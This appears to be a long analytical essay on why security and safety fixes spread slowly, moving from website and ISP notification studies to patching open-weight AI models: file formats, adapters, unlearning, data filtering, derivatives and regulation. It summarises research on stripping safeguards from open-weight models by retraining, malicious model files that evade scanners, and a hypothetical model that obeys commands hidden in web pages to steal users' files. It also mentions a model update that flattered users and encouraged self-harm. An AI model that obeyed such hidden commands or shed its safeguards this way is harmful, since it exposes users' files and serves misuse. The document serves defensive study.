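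Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of parties about security problems such as industrial control systems exposed to the public internet. They varied the recipient, the level of detail and the language of the messages, then monitored the machines for several weeks. Detailed emails sent directly to a network's registered contact worked best, ahead of notices sent through national computer emergency teams. Reminders did not help, and most of the people contacted took no action. Those who did often repaired only some of their machines.

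In the same year, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tried to reach the owners of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites (*Hey, You Have a Problem*, 2016). Of the 35,832 reports they sent, only 2,064 (5.8%) demonstrably arrived. Owners who read a report fixed the problem about 40% of the time. Together, these rates imply roughly 2.3 repairs for every 100 reports sent. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable. Far more sites had become safe than owners had received reports, so much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Compared with the control group, the campaign made a statistically significant but marginal difference.

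These results suggest that finding the right person was harder than persuading them. In *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), a later experiment with more than 24,000 domains, Stock and other colleagues therefore tried telephone calls and social media. Neither looked more promising than email. Spam filters stopped many messages, some recipients did not trust the sender, and others knew about the fault but hesitated to fix it.

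A German experiment had much better results. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) picked 4,754 websites whose visitor-tracking settings exposed their owners to legal liability. They randomly varied the sender and wording of the notifications to owners, and whether they came by email or post.

| Group | Share that fixed the problem |
|---|---|
| No message | 9.2% |
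| Email from computer scientists about privacy | 33.9% |
| Letter from a legal research group about compliance | 76.3% |
| All notified owners | 56.6% |

The best and worst messages differed in sender, wording and medium, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of any one of these. Owners also had unusually strong reasons to fix this fault, because the fix was a small change to the site and leaving the fault alone could bring a legal claim. In Ozment and Schechter's terms, the letter told owners about a penalty they already faced, which a letter about a fault that harms only other people could not do.

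### Quarantining infected customers

Besides writing to customers, an internet provider can quarantine a connection, so that the customer's browser shows only a page explaining the problem and a few sites that help solve it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues tested this in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019) with 220 customers of a medium-sized provider. The customers' cameras, video recorders and other devices were infected with Mirai, malware that uses such devices to attack other people's systems.

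Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were free of the Mirai infection. Customers who received only an email did no better than a control group that heard nothing. But in the control group and two other networks, 58 to 74% of customers recovered without any notice. Quarantine therefore added 18 to 34 percentage points, a large effect but much smaller than one would infer from the 92% alone. Restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory, which may explain some of the recoveries without notice. Many customers misunderstood the problem and ran antivirus software on computers that were not infected.

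Another study by Çetin and colleagues, *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), followed 1,688 customers whose equipment attackers could use to flood other networks with traffic. The repair rate was 87% with quarantine, 76% with email alone and over half with no notice. Email seems to have helped here, perhaps because the provider was writing to its own customers, whose addresses it knew. Quarantined customers had the highest repair rate even though they could release themselves by clicking a button.

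Few providers have much reason to run such a system. They pay for the support calls and risk annoying their customers, while most of the benefit goes to the people the infected devices would have attacked.

A resolver without the new root key suffers an interruption much like quarantine, and most networks that failed in 2018 recovered within days. But a quarantining provider can scan the customer's connection again and block it if the fault is still there. ICANN cannot do this to an operator who ends the interruption by turning DNSSEC off.

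## What a safety patch to an open-weight model can change

In the earlier cases, engineers had a working fix but had trouble getting other people to install it. With an open-weight model, the fix itself may not work, especially if the fault is in the weights rather than the surrounding software.

A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model that ran on the company's own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It could not do this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

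### Four places for a patch

For years, many developers published weights in pickle, a Python file format that can hold commands as well as data. Opening a pickle file can run those commands, so an attacker can use a malicious model file to take over the machine that loads it. A newer format, safetensors, holds only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. A publisher can save the same weights in safetensors, and an operator can install loading code that blocks hidden commands.

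If the software that runs the model has a flaw that lets outsiders into the server, the patch is an ordinary software update, perhaps a few changed lines of code. The update normally works for models derived from the original too, because it doesn't change the weights.

Many operators also put safeguards around the model, such as standing instructions that the software adds to every user's message, or a second AI model, called a guard model, that checks requests and answers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that anyone with the weights can easily switch such safeguards off, but still recommends them because they prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users.

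The last place is the weights themselves. At two bytes per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes.

| What has the fault | What the patch consists of | Size | Who has to install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File format and loading code | The same weights in a safer format, or corrected code | The whole model again, or a small update | The publisher converts the file; each operator downloads it or updates the loading code |
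| Software that runs the model | Corrected code | Usually a small update | Each operator, or the cloud company that runs the software for them |
| Filters and instructions | New text, new rules or a guard model | From one sentence to several gigabytes | Whoever runs the service |
| Weights | A new model or a small add-on | From under a megabyte to the whole model | Each operator, including those running derivatives |

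### Why weights are harder to correct than code

Programmers can usually trace a software flaw to specific lines of code, but no line makes a model answer a dangerous question. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes safety-related information as distributed across many directions in the weights. Freezing some weights during fine-tuning did not adequately preserve safety because changes to the others could still overwrite that information.

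In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove one ability from a finished model and leave the rest intact. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as geography and the programming language Perl, in models with up to eight billion parameters. No method they tested both removed the ability selectively and prevented it from returning when someone retrained the model.

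In one experiment, the edited models refused all 159 geography questions. But when given possible answers that included the right one, they picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. A developer who tested this patch only with direct questions would have thought it had removed the knowledge.

The attempts to remove Perl often damaged Bash scripting skills before they had removed enough Perl. Narrower edits did not measurably damage related skills, but a little retraining restored at least half of the lost Perl ability. Proud and Fram concede that they did not test real weapons knowledge or the largest models, but their results show that a patch can look successful in one test and fail in another.

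A small change can also disappear when the developer saves the file, because developers often train at high precision and publish at lower precision to save space. In a common 16-bit format, the possible values near 0.0123 are about 0.00006 apart. If a patch moves a weight of that size by less than about 0.00003, saving rounds it back to its old value. In an early experiment by Proud and Fram, the effect of an edit was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than during training, although other differences in the arithmetic may have contributed. A developer therefore has to test the file that operators will run, and operators who compress it further have to test it again.

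### Replacing the whole model

The most thorough patch is a new release. The developer retrains the model, tests it and publishes a complete new set of weights. Operators then download the weights, check that their own products still work and repeat any fine-tuning they had done. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies typically publish major versions only once or twice a year, so a known fault may stay in use for months.

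An operator can sometimes avoid repeating the fine-tuning by subtracting the old base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and adding the difference to the new base model. If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and the new release sets that weight at 0.48, the transferred value is 0.51. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) reports that this often works about as well as fine-tuning the new model, for example when moving between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Meta's Llama.

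Those two versions are closely related. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) warns that simply adding the fine-tuning difference to a new base model may fail if the two base models started from different random values or learned from different data. The same weight may then have a different function in each model, so the difference has to be rearranged to fit. If the original fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards, the transfer may weaken the new model's too.

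### Small add-ons

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the software loads with the original model. An operator who dislikes the result can remove it. Arif and colleagues, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM, tested an even smaller patch that works like 50 invisible words in front of every request. For the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each "word" is a list of 4,096 numbers. The whole patch is 204,800 numbers, 0.003% as many as the model has, and takes up about 0.4 megabytes.

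To make the patch, the researchers collected answers from a safer model and adjusted the 50 invisible words until the faulty model imitated those answers. They then trained the invisible words further on pairs of answers so that the patched model would favour the safer answer in each pair. The faulty model's own weights never changed. The safer model can belong to a different family, and the company making the patch needs only its answers.

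On Llama 2, the patch reduced toxic language by 69%, compared with 73% for a conventional adapter with 40 million parameters. It slowed the model by 2.5%, while the adapter slowed it by 24%. Merely instructing the model to generate safe responses helped only slightly.

Combining patches was much harder. The researchers made one patch for toxic language and another for gender bias, then tried several ways of using both.

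| Patch on Llama 2 | Toxicity rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% |
| Average of the toxicity and bias patches | 100% |
| Bias patch trained to follow the toxicity patch | 83% |
| Toxicity patch retrained to reduce bias as well | 58% |

The 83% result gives little support for the paper's conclusion that simply joining patches can cover several risks. Software companies can usually fix one flaw this month and another the next, but a company that patches a model this way may have to retrain the whole patch for each new fix and check that the earlier repairs still work.

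### Carrying a patch over to derivatives

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data is harmless. One patch that worked for every derivative of a model would spare each owner from repeating the safety training.

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, made such an adapter for each of five models. They trained each adapter to make a copy of the model with deliberately weakened safeguards behave like the safe original. They then kept only the parts in layers that reacted more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. They fitted the adapter to a derivative by using a few examples to adjust its strength in each layer, which is set by a single number.

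They tested it on derivatives they had fine-tuned themselves for four tasks, such as sorting news articles. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points, and accuracy on the tasks barely changed. The drop averaged about 22 points for the smallest Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, but only about 4 for Llama 3. The patched Llama derivatives still gave harmful answers to about 36% of the test requests, roughly as often as the original model. The adapter had undone the harm from fine-tuning but had not corrected Llama's existing weaknesses.

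Han and Takahashi (2026) ran a harder test in *Safety Direction Adapter*, using derivatives that other people had published. They gave the original chat model thousands of harmful and harmless requests and recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it answered. For each layer, they subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction. The adapter strengthens the part of the layer's output that lies along this direction, by 20% in the smaller models and 40% in the larger ones. Finding the directions took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor and required no training. An operator can load the adapter on any derivative of the same base model.

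The main study tested eight derivatives of small Llama models and four of small Qwen models, though one of the eight was actually the version of Llama from before its chat training. Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives of a larger model from each family. They used 15 public tests with 12,538 prompts and scored each model from 0 to 100 on four measures, where higher is better on all four. The table shows the average change in points when they added the adapter.

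| Base model (number of derivatives) | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters (8) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion (4) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion (4) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen, 27 billion (4) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

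The patch made every group of models safer on average, but every group also refused more harmless requests. For the small Llama models, fine-tuning had lowered the score for refusing harmful requests by 4.9 points. The patch more than reversed that drop, so the patched derivatives refused harmful requests more reliably than the original model. For the largest model, the loss of usefulness slightly outweighed the gain in safety if all four measures count equally. A hospital and a cybersecurity company would probably weigh the measures differently.

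These averages also include derivatives that the patch made worse. Three of the eight small Llama derivatives lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points overall. For one of them, a new version of the adapter, built with ordinary instructions as the harmless examples, turned a 1.8-point loss into a 0.5-point gain. A patch may therefore need adjusting for individual derivatives, which would reduce the savings from making only one.

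Han and Takahashi compared their adapter with two earlier methods, SafetyLock and RESTA, on the small Llama derivatives. SafetyLock made the models refuse so many harmless requests that their average score fell by 2.4 points. RESTA matched the adapter's average gain of 2.3 points; it improved safety less but did not increase needless refusals.

Differences of a point or two are weak evidence because the three AI models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22% of them. Relying on one judge could turn an apparent safety gain into a loss. The prompts used to build and test the adapter also came from the same collections, and nobody tried attacks designed to defeat it. Han and Takahashi warn that someone could repurpose the adapter to weaken a model's refusals, so they plan a staged release.

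### Who wants the patch

Some patches protect the operator, the party running the model, such as a model loader that refuses to run commands hidden in the model's files. Such a patch can spread without first reaching a critical number of users if the protection is worth the effort of installing it. Some operators will still miss it, as some missed the new DNSSEC root key, but they have no reason to resist it.

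A use-restricting patch limits what whoever runs the model can do with it. Suppose 1,000 people have a model that could help someone plan a poisoning, and ten of them want that help. If the other 990 install a patch that makes the model refuse, adoption reaches 99%, but all ten can still get help from the old version. Wider adoption won't make the patch attractive to them, because the patch removes the help they want.

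The same file can be a protection or a restriction, depending on who runs the model. A bank with a customer chatbot wants it to refuse requests for scam emails, since the bank would be blamed for the answers. The Safety Direction Adapter would protect that bank. Han and Takahashi designed it for this situation, where a possible attacker can type requests but cannot change the weights. For a fraudster running the model at home, the adapter would be a restriction, and he could choose not to load it.

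Many operators are neither at risk nor malicious. A hobbyist who uses a model to summarise articles gains almost nothing from a patch against weapons advice and loses little by installing it. These operators are like the domain owners who never got round to setting up DNSSEC, and easy or automatic installation could get the patch onto their systems.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Such a safeguard has to be in the first public version, because releasing a safer version later does not change the copies people already have. One approach simulates tampering during training so that the model learns to resist it. Another, called unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge from the model.

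Neither has yet produced lasting protection. Researchers often report that their safeguards withstand hostile retraining on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when others tested these safeguards, the best withstood only several hundred steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. The longer-lasting safeguards tended to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

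Developers' results differ from outsiders' partly because of how durability is measured. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows through several case studies that tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. A safeguard may resist the kind of tampering its designers tried but fail against another. Developers should therefore say exactly which attacks a safeguard has withstood.

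In a 2026 study, researchers removed the safeguards from all 21 leading open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

A safeguard that can be removed can still be useful. If removing it takes a skilled team several weeks, fewer people will manage it. But this protects the public only until one team publishes an altered copy that anyone can use.

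### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model that never learned a piece of information is harder to misuse than one trained not to reveal it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A simple program that searched for suspicious terms flagged less than 10% of the documents. In one version, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In another, for the final stage of training, a small AI classifier decided which flagged documents to keep. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

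The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, using 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand.

The comparison has limits. The researchers trained their models only until the unfiltered one scored 50% on a multiple-choice test of the relevant biology, where guessing would give 25%. A larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from the remaining text. Casper and colleagues also cite an OpenAI study in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss, so the details of the method may matter a great deal. Bengio and colleagues likewise call filtering more robust than unlearning, but they rely on O'Brien's study, and Casper co-wrote all three papers.

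Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge of whole fields of science than for removing simple habits such as offensive language. It is also difficult when the same knowledge has good and bad uses. For example, a model that cannot recognise a security flaw cannot help a criminal exploit it or a company repair it.

Filtering information out of a model's training data also doesn't stop the model from using that information if someone supplies it later. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. A model with a search tool could find such information itself. One of the safeguards added after training helped against information supplied in the prompt, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attack that both retrained the model and put the information in the prompt.

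Casper and colleagues question whether cost is much of a barrier, since even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker may have more trouble finding suitable text to train on, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

Filtering cannot repair a model that has already learned the material, so a developer who discovers the danger late has to train a new one. Tse and colleagues describe early attempts to make this less wasteful by confining a dangerous ability to a separate part of the model during training, so the developer can leave that part out of the public release. Researchers have so far shown this only in small models.

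## Who can push a patch through the open-weight ecosystem

A model running on its owner's machine works without anyone else accepting it, so nobody can force an upgrade by rejecting the old version. In other systems this is possible, at least in principle. A website needs browsers to accept its certificate, a Bitcoin miner needs nodes to accept its blocks, and even a network that stays on IPv4 needs other networks to keep IPv4 running.

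Others can block an old version of a model only before the file reaches the user's machine, or when the user needs someone else's software or hardware to run it.

### From the developer to a private copy

Developers usually publish weights on a hosting site. The largest, Hugging Face, had about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). The developer can remove the old version from its page there or replace it with corrected weights, and Hugging Face can delete a model or attach a warning to it. Bengio and colleagues think removal deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one can look for a copy that somebody has kept or posted elsewhere. Siddiq and colleagues found that five hosting sites enforce security unevenly, so a file that one site rejects may be available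 on another.

The software that loads the weights could also block withdrawn models. It might compare the file's hash with a list of those models, but this check would miss every fine-tuned or compressed derivative, because each has a different hash. A user could also keep an old version of the software or, if it is open source, delete the check.

Cloud companies have more control when they run a model as a service, because they choose which version to load and can replace it for all their customers at once. Customers who rent bare machines load the weights themselves. A model with seven billion parameters fits on a good home computer, but one with 600 billion takes up 1.2 terabytes, or 300 gigabytes after heavy compression, so most of its users need a company with the right hardware. Cloud companies therefore have the most influence over the largest models, which are often the most capable.

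| Who has the model | What they can refuse | Who can avoid the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | To offer the old version on its own page | Anyone who has a copy or finds one elsewhere |
| Hosting site | Uploads and downloads of the old version | People who use another site or already have the file |
| Maker of a derivative | To build on the old version | People who keep using an older derivative |
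| Maker of the loading software | Unsafe formats and listed files | Users who change a setting or keep the old software |
| Cloud company that runs the model as a service | To run the old version | Customers who load it on a rented machine |
| Owner of a private copy | To run the old version on their own machine | Everyone else |

### How derivatives branch

The makers of derivatives are the hardest group to coordinate because there are so many of them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the links that makers declare. IBM's Granite 3.1 had a family of 147 models. Eighteen came directly from IBM's original, five of them fine-tuned and 13 compressed. Only two of the 18 had derivatives of their own, but the family still reached five generations. Some families reached nearly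 40 generations.

If IBM corrected the original model, each maker down the line would have to decide whether to rebuild. If each did so 80% of the time, the correction would reach a derivative four steps from the original 41% of the time (0.8⁴) and one ten steps away 11% of the time. A patch that works directly on derivatives avoids this chain, but somebody still has to find the derivatives' owners.

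Derivatives are hard to find. The study could include only declared links, so a developer using the same records would miss any derivative whose maker had not named the original. Descriptions also get shorter with each generation, averaging about half the length of the parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues did not track safety warnings, but a warning on the original's page could easily be missing from descriptions like these.

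A developer could try to use the licence to make updating a legal duty. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, already told users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But derivative models don't always keep the original licence. In about 15% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, the derivative had a different licence from its parent. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms. Enforcement is also weak. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

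### Flagged models that people still use

Hugging Face displays warnings from outside security scanners, so researchers can study what happens after a warning. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that one company, Protect AI, had flagged by January 2026.

The flags mostly mark unsafe files, which may contain code that runs when somebody loads the model or an unsafe operation that runs when somebody uses it. They don't measure whether a model would help someone make a weapon. They cover one kind of fault in a model's behaviour, a backdoor, which is a hidden change to the model's structure that alters its answers when a particular input appears. None of the 289 models whose use the researchers examined most closely had a backdoor flag.

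| Where flagged models appeared | Count |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in public code | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| Projects naming at least one | 5,040 |
| Separate mentions in code | 21,313 |
| Derivatives built on flagged models | 419 |
| Web applications on Hugging Face using one | 1,239 |

A mention in code does not prove anybody ran the model. The most frequently mentioned model was a dummy Hugging Face made for testing software. The study also counted mentions without tracking them over time, so it can't show how many projects dropped a model after the warning.

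The researchers therefore examined how the code loaded the models. They found 533 places where a program opened a flagged file in a way that could trigger the fault. In 272 of them, the programmer had used a command with no protective setting, and in the other 261 had left the available setting out or turned it off. Some of the 261 may be safer than the researchers assumed, because recent versions of PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building models, apply the protection by default.

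The derivatives are less alarming than the mentions in code. People had downloaded the 419 derivatives 22,963 times in total, an average of about 55 times each. Four of the flagged models accounted for 206 of them, so contacting the makers of those four families would cover about half of the derivatives. One of the four, a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, had 24 derivatives, of which only four had moved to a safer file format.

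The 1,239 web applications run on Hugging Face's service. Hugging Face could stop them, just as a browser maker could stop accepting a certificate, but it would sometimes be punishing people for a false alarm. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a language model with over a million downloads that Hugging Face's scanner marked as suspicious, though they read its code and found nothing wrong. They also built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Blocking every flagged file would therefore anger honest publishers and still miss some attackers.

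### The move from pickle to safetensors

Many of those flags come from the pickle format, whose files can run commands when somebody opens them. Security researchers had publicised the danger by 2011, but PyTorch used pickle to save models, so pickle became the usual format for sharing them. Attackers have since uploaded pickle models that steal passwords or give outsiders control of the victim's machine.

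In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, the replacement format that holds no commands. Publishers had to convert their existing models, so Hugging Face built a tool that converted them and proposed the new file to the model's owner, who only had to accept it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that developers who switched before December 2023 mostly relied on this tool. The tool had to open pickle files to convert them, and in February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could use this to hijack the tool.

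Many publishers kept the pickle file beside the new one so that older software would still work, much as networks run IPv4 and IPv6 together. Nobody loses access, but the unsafe file stays in circulation.

PyTorch's developers instead restricted what a pickle file could do. In late 2022 they added an optional loader that runs only a short list of approved commands. About two years later, in version 2.6, they made it the default, so programs would refuse any file that needed other commands unless the programmer specified otherwise.

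This was the closest the ecosystem came to a browser's cut-off date. But a programmer who wants to open a file in PyTorch can change the setting that blocks it, while a website's owner cannot change the settings in a visitor's browser. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) that offered only pickle files, and found that the restricted loader would have rejected at least one model in 15.4% of them. Some software library maintainers turned the restriction off because their users wanted old models to keep working.

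Kellas and colleagues also checked which file formats Hugging Face repositories contained at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last point, 44.9% still contained a pickle file. Between a fifth and just over a quarter offered only pickle, depending on which of the study's figures is used. These pickle-only repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded and had more than 400 million downloads a month. Repositories with both formats had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads, but that count doesn't distinguish which file people opened.

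PyTorch had changed its default too recently for the count to show the full effect. By April 2026, safetensors was the default format on Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A large stock of old pickle files could still remain, since a new default doesn't convert models that their owners no longer maintain.

In the same announcement, Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the foundation that oversees PyTorch, so that no single company would own it. The two teams are working to let PyTorch itself save models in the format. If that becomes the default, programmers who never think about file formats will stop producing new pickle files. SHA-256 spread similarly once certificate authorities used it in the certificates they issued without waiting for website owners to ask.

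For the old files, Kellas and colleagues propose a loader that works out what each software library's models need to do when they open and blocks everything else. In their test, it stopped all 84 malicious models and opened 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. It did better than PyTorch's restricted loader on the same models, but about one harmless model in five still wouldn't open, which gives users a reason to switch the protection off.

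Some models have an unusual design and come with their own program code, which the user has to agree to run. This code is another possible route for attack, because storing a model's weights in Safetensors does nothing to check it. Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories with such code across the five hosting sites. Their example of a model that asks users to run its code is R1, one of the best-known open-weight models, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

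The move to safetensors is a favourable case for an open-weight upgrade. The new format protects the person who loads the model, conversion takes little effort, and the largest hosting site promoted it from the start. Even so, almost half of the popular repositories still contained the old format after two and a half years. A use-restricting patch limits what operators can do with a model, so they would have no self-interest in adopting it.

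### Automatic updates, pinned versions and exposed servers

Some users would receive a corrected model without doing anything. Many programs load a model from Hugging Face by name, and unless the programmer has specified a version, Hugging Face's software downloads the current files if they have changed. If the model's developer replaces the weights under the same name, these users get the new weights the next time their programs load the model online. Copies that run offline, or that somebody has saved under another name, don't change.

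The programmer can turn off automatic replacement by pinning the model to one exact version. Hugging Face recommends pinning in its documentation, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Without it, an attacker who takes over a trusted publisher's account could send malicious files to everyone who loads the model by name. But pinning also blocks safety patches. The study does not report how many programmers follow the advice, so it can't be used to estimate how far an automatic replacement would reach.

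Ordinary software has a partial solution to this conflict. Programmers pin the versions of the packages they depend on, and a separate tool warns them when a pinned version has a known flaw and suggests a newer one. Nguyen and colleagues found that comparable tools for AI models don't exist or aren't mature yet. A warning on Hugging Face stays on the model's page, where a programmer who chose the model two years ago is unlikely to see it.

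The software that runs the models also goes unpatched. In late 2024 the security company Oligo found nearly 10,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for open-weight models, and judged about a quarter of them vulnerable to flaws it had reported. The count is old, covers only one program, and leaves out servers that outsiders can't reach. But these operators had a strong reason to update, since the flaws put their own machines at risk.

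### What governments can order

A government can shut down a model that runs on its developer's servers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The same order could not have switched off published weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

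The European Union has the most explicit power over a model already on the market. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with enforcement powers starting in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall is supposed to deal with copies that people already have, but the developer of an open-weight model can't find or delete most of those copies.

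The Act can also make someone who modifies a model responsible for the changes. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning and retraining that removes safeguards both use far less. The threshold spares hobbyists a heavy burden, but it also means that nearly all makers of derivatives have no duty under these rules to adopt a patch.

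US policy in 2026 has mostly left open-weight models alone. In August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing models before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), it covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which developers would submit voluntarily. Open-weight models could face review later if their abilities advanced sharply. By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that its coverage was unclear. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state recall a model.

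Much of the ecosystem is also outside the reach of American and European regulators, since the best open-weight models come from China. Özcan and colleagues reported in 2025 that China's interim rules on generative AI applied to both open and closed models, but dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The Chinese government could presumably make DeepSeek or Alibaba publish a patch and use it in their own services, but it would have no more power than the companies over copies abroad.

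Hugging Face and the largest Western cloud companies are American, so the US government could order them to stop offering an unpatched Chinese model. That would affect the many users who care more about convenience than about that particular version. But the order would not remove the model from Chinese hosting sites such as ModelScope, where American users could still download it.

The companies with this power are also among the strongest defenders of open weights. In July 2026 Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and more than a hundred others signed a letter supporting open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, which it says lower the cost of AI across industries (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight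 AI models*). A company can support open weights and still remove a version with a known fault, but one that has publicly defended access will probably want strong evidence before it refuses a popular model, especially if its competitors still offer it.

### The argument that openness speeds repair

Supporters of open weights reply that openness makes faults easier to find and fix. Bengio and colleagues accept that publishing the weights lets more people test a model, look for vulnerabilities and work on improvements, but add that this doesn't guarantee anyone will find the flaws. Outsiders can also publish a patch without waiting for the developer, who may have lost interest or gone out of business. And companies under attack can defend themselves with a capable model on their own machines, regardless of what an outside supplier decides.

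The history of safetensors supports part of this. Outside specialists audited the format, HiddenLayer found the weakness in the conversion tool, and university researchers built a better way to open old files. A single company working in private might well have taken longer.

Openness also helps attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, whose developers' monitoring would make a direct search harder. Publishing a flaw makes everyone who hasn't installed the fix easier to attack. The developer of a closed model can fix it for every user before announcing the flaw.

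Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, while Bengio and colleagues say only that the lead is less than a year. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, this lead gives others some time to prepare before anyone can download a model that has it. The lead helps only if somebody recognises the danger in the closed model during that time.

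Openness helps people find and write fixes more than it helps get those fixes installed. Programmers had known for eleven years that pickle files were dangerous when safetensors appeared, and two and a half years later millions of people were still downloading models in pickle format. More outside researchers could shorten the wait for a fix, but they cannot give an operator a reason to install one that removes something the operator wants.

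## Planning one open-weight patch and judging whether it worked

A developer planning a safety patch can start by estimating how much of the model's use the patch will reach. The following example and its figures are invented. A company has published the weights of a model that businesses use to read documents and write code. A year later, it finds a fault and publishes a patched version under the same name.

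| How people run the model | Share of all use | Uptake of the patch | Share of all use patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hosted services | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Downloads that follow the latest version | 35% | 50% | 17.5% |
| Derivatives | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Private copies | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 57% |

A few companies can patch nearly all hosted use in days. Only half of the second group gets patched, because some programs run offline and some owners go back to the old version when the new one breaks their product. Most makers of derivatives never rebuild them on the patched version, and nobody can update the private copies.

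### What 57% is worth

Suppose the fault makes the model obey commands hidden in web pages, so an attacker can plant a page that steals the files of anyone who uses the model to read it. Patching makes each user safer whether or not others patch. If attacks are spread evenly across all use of the model, the patch removes 57% of the harm if it stops every attack on patched users, or 46% if it stops four in five.

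Now suppose the model can give useful instructions for making a nerve agent. Someone who wants them needs only one unpatched copy, so one person can defeat the patch by posting a copy publicly. If 10,000 people have unpatched copies and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of posting theirs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Even if 90% deleted their copies, the chance would still be 63%. It would fall to about 10% only if 99% deleted theirs.

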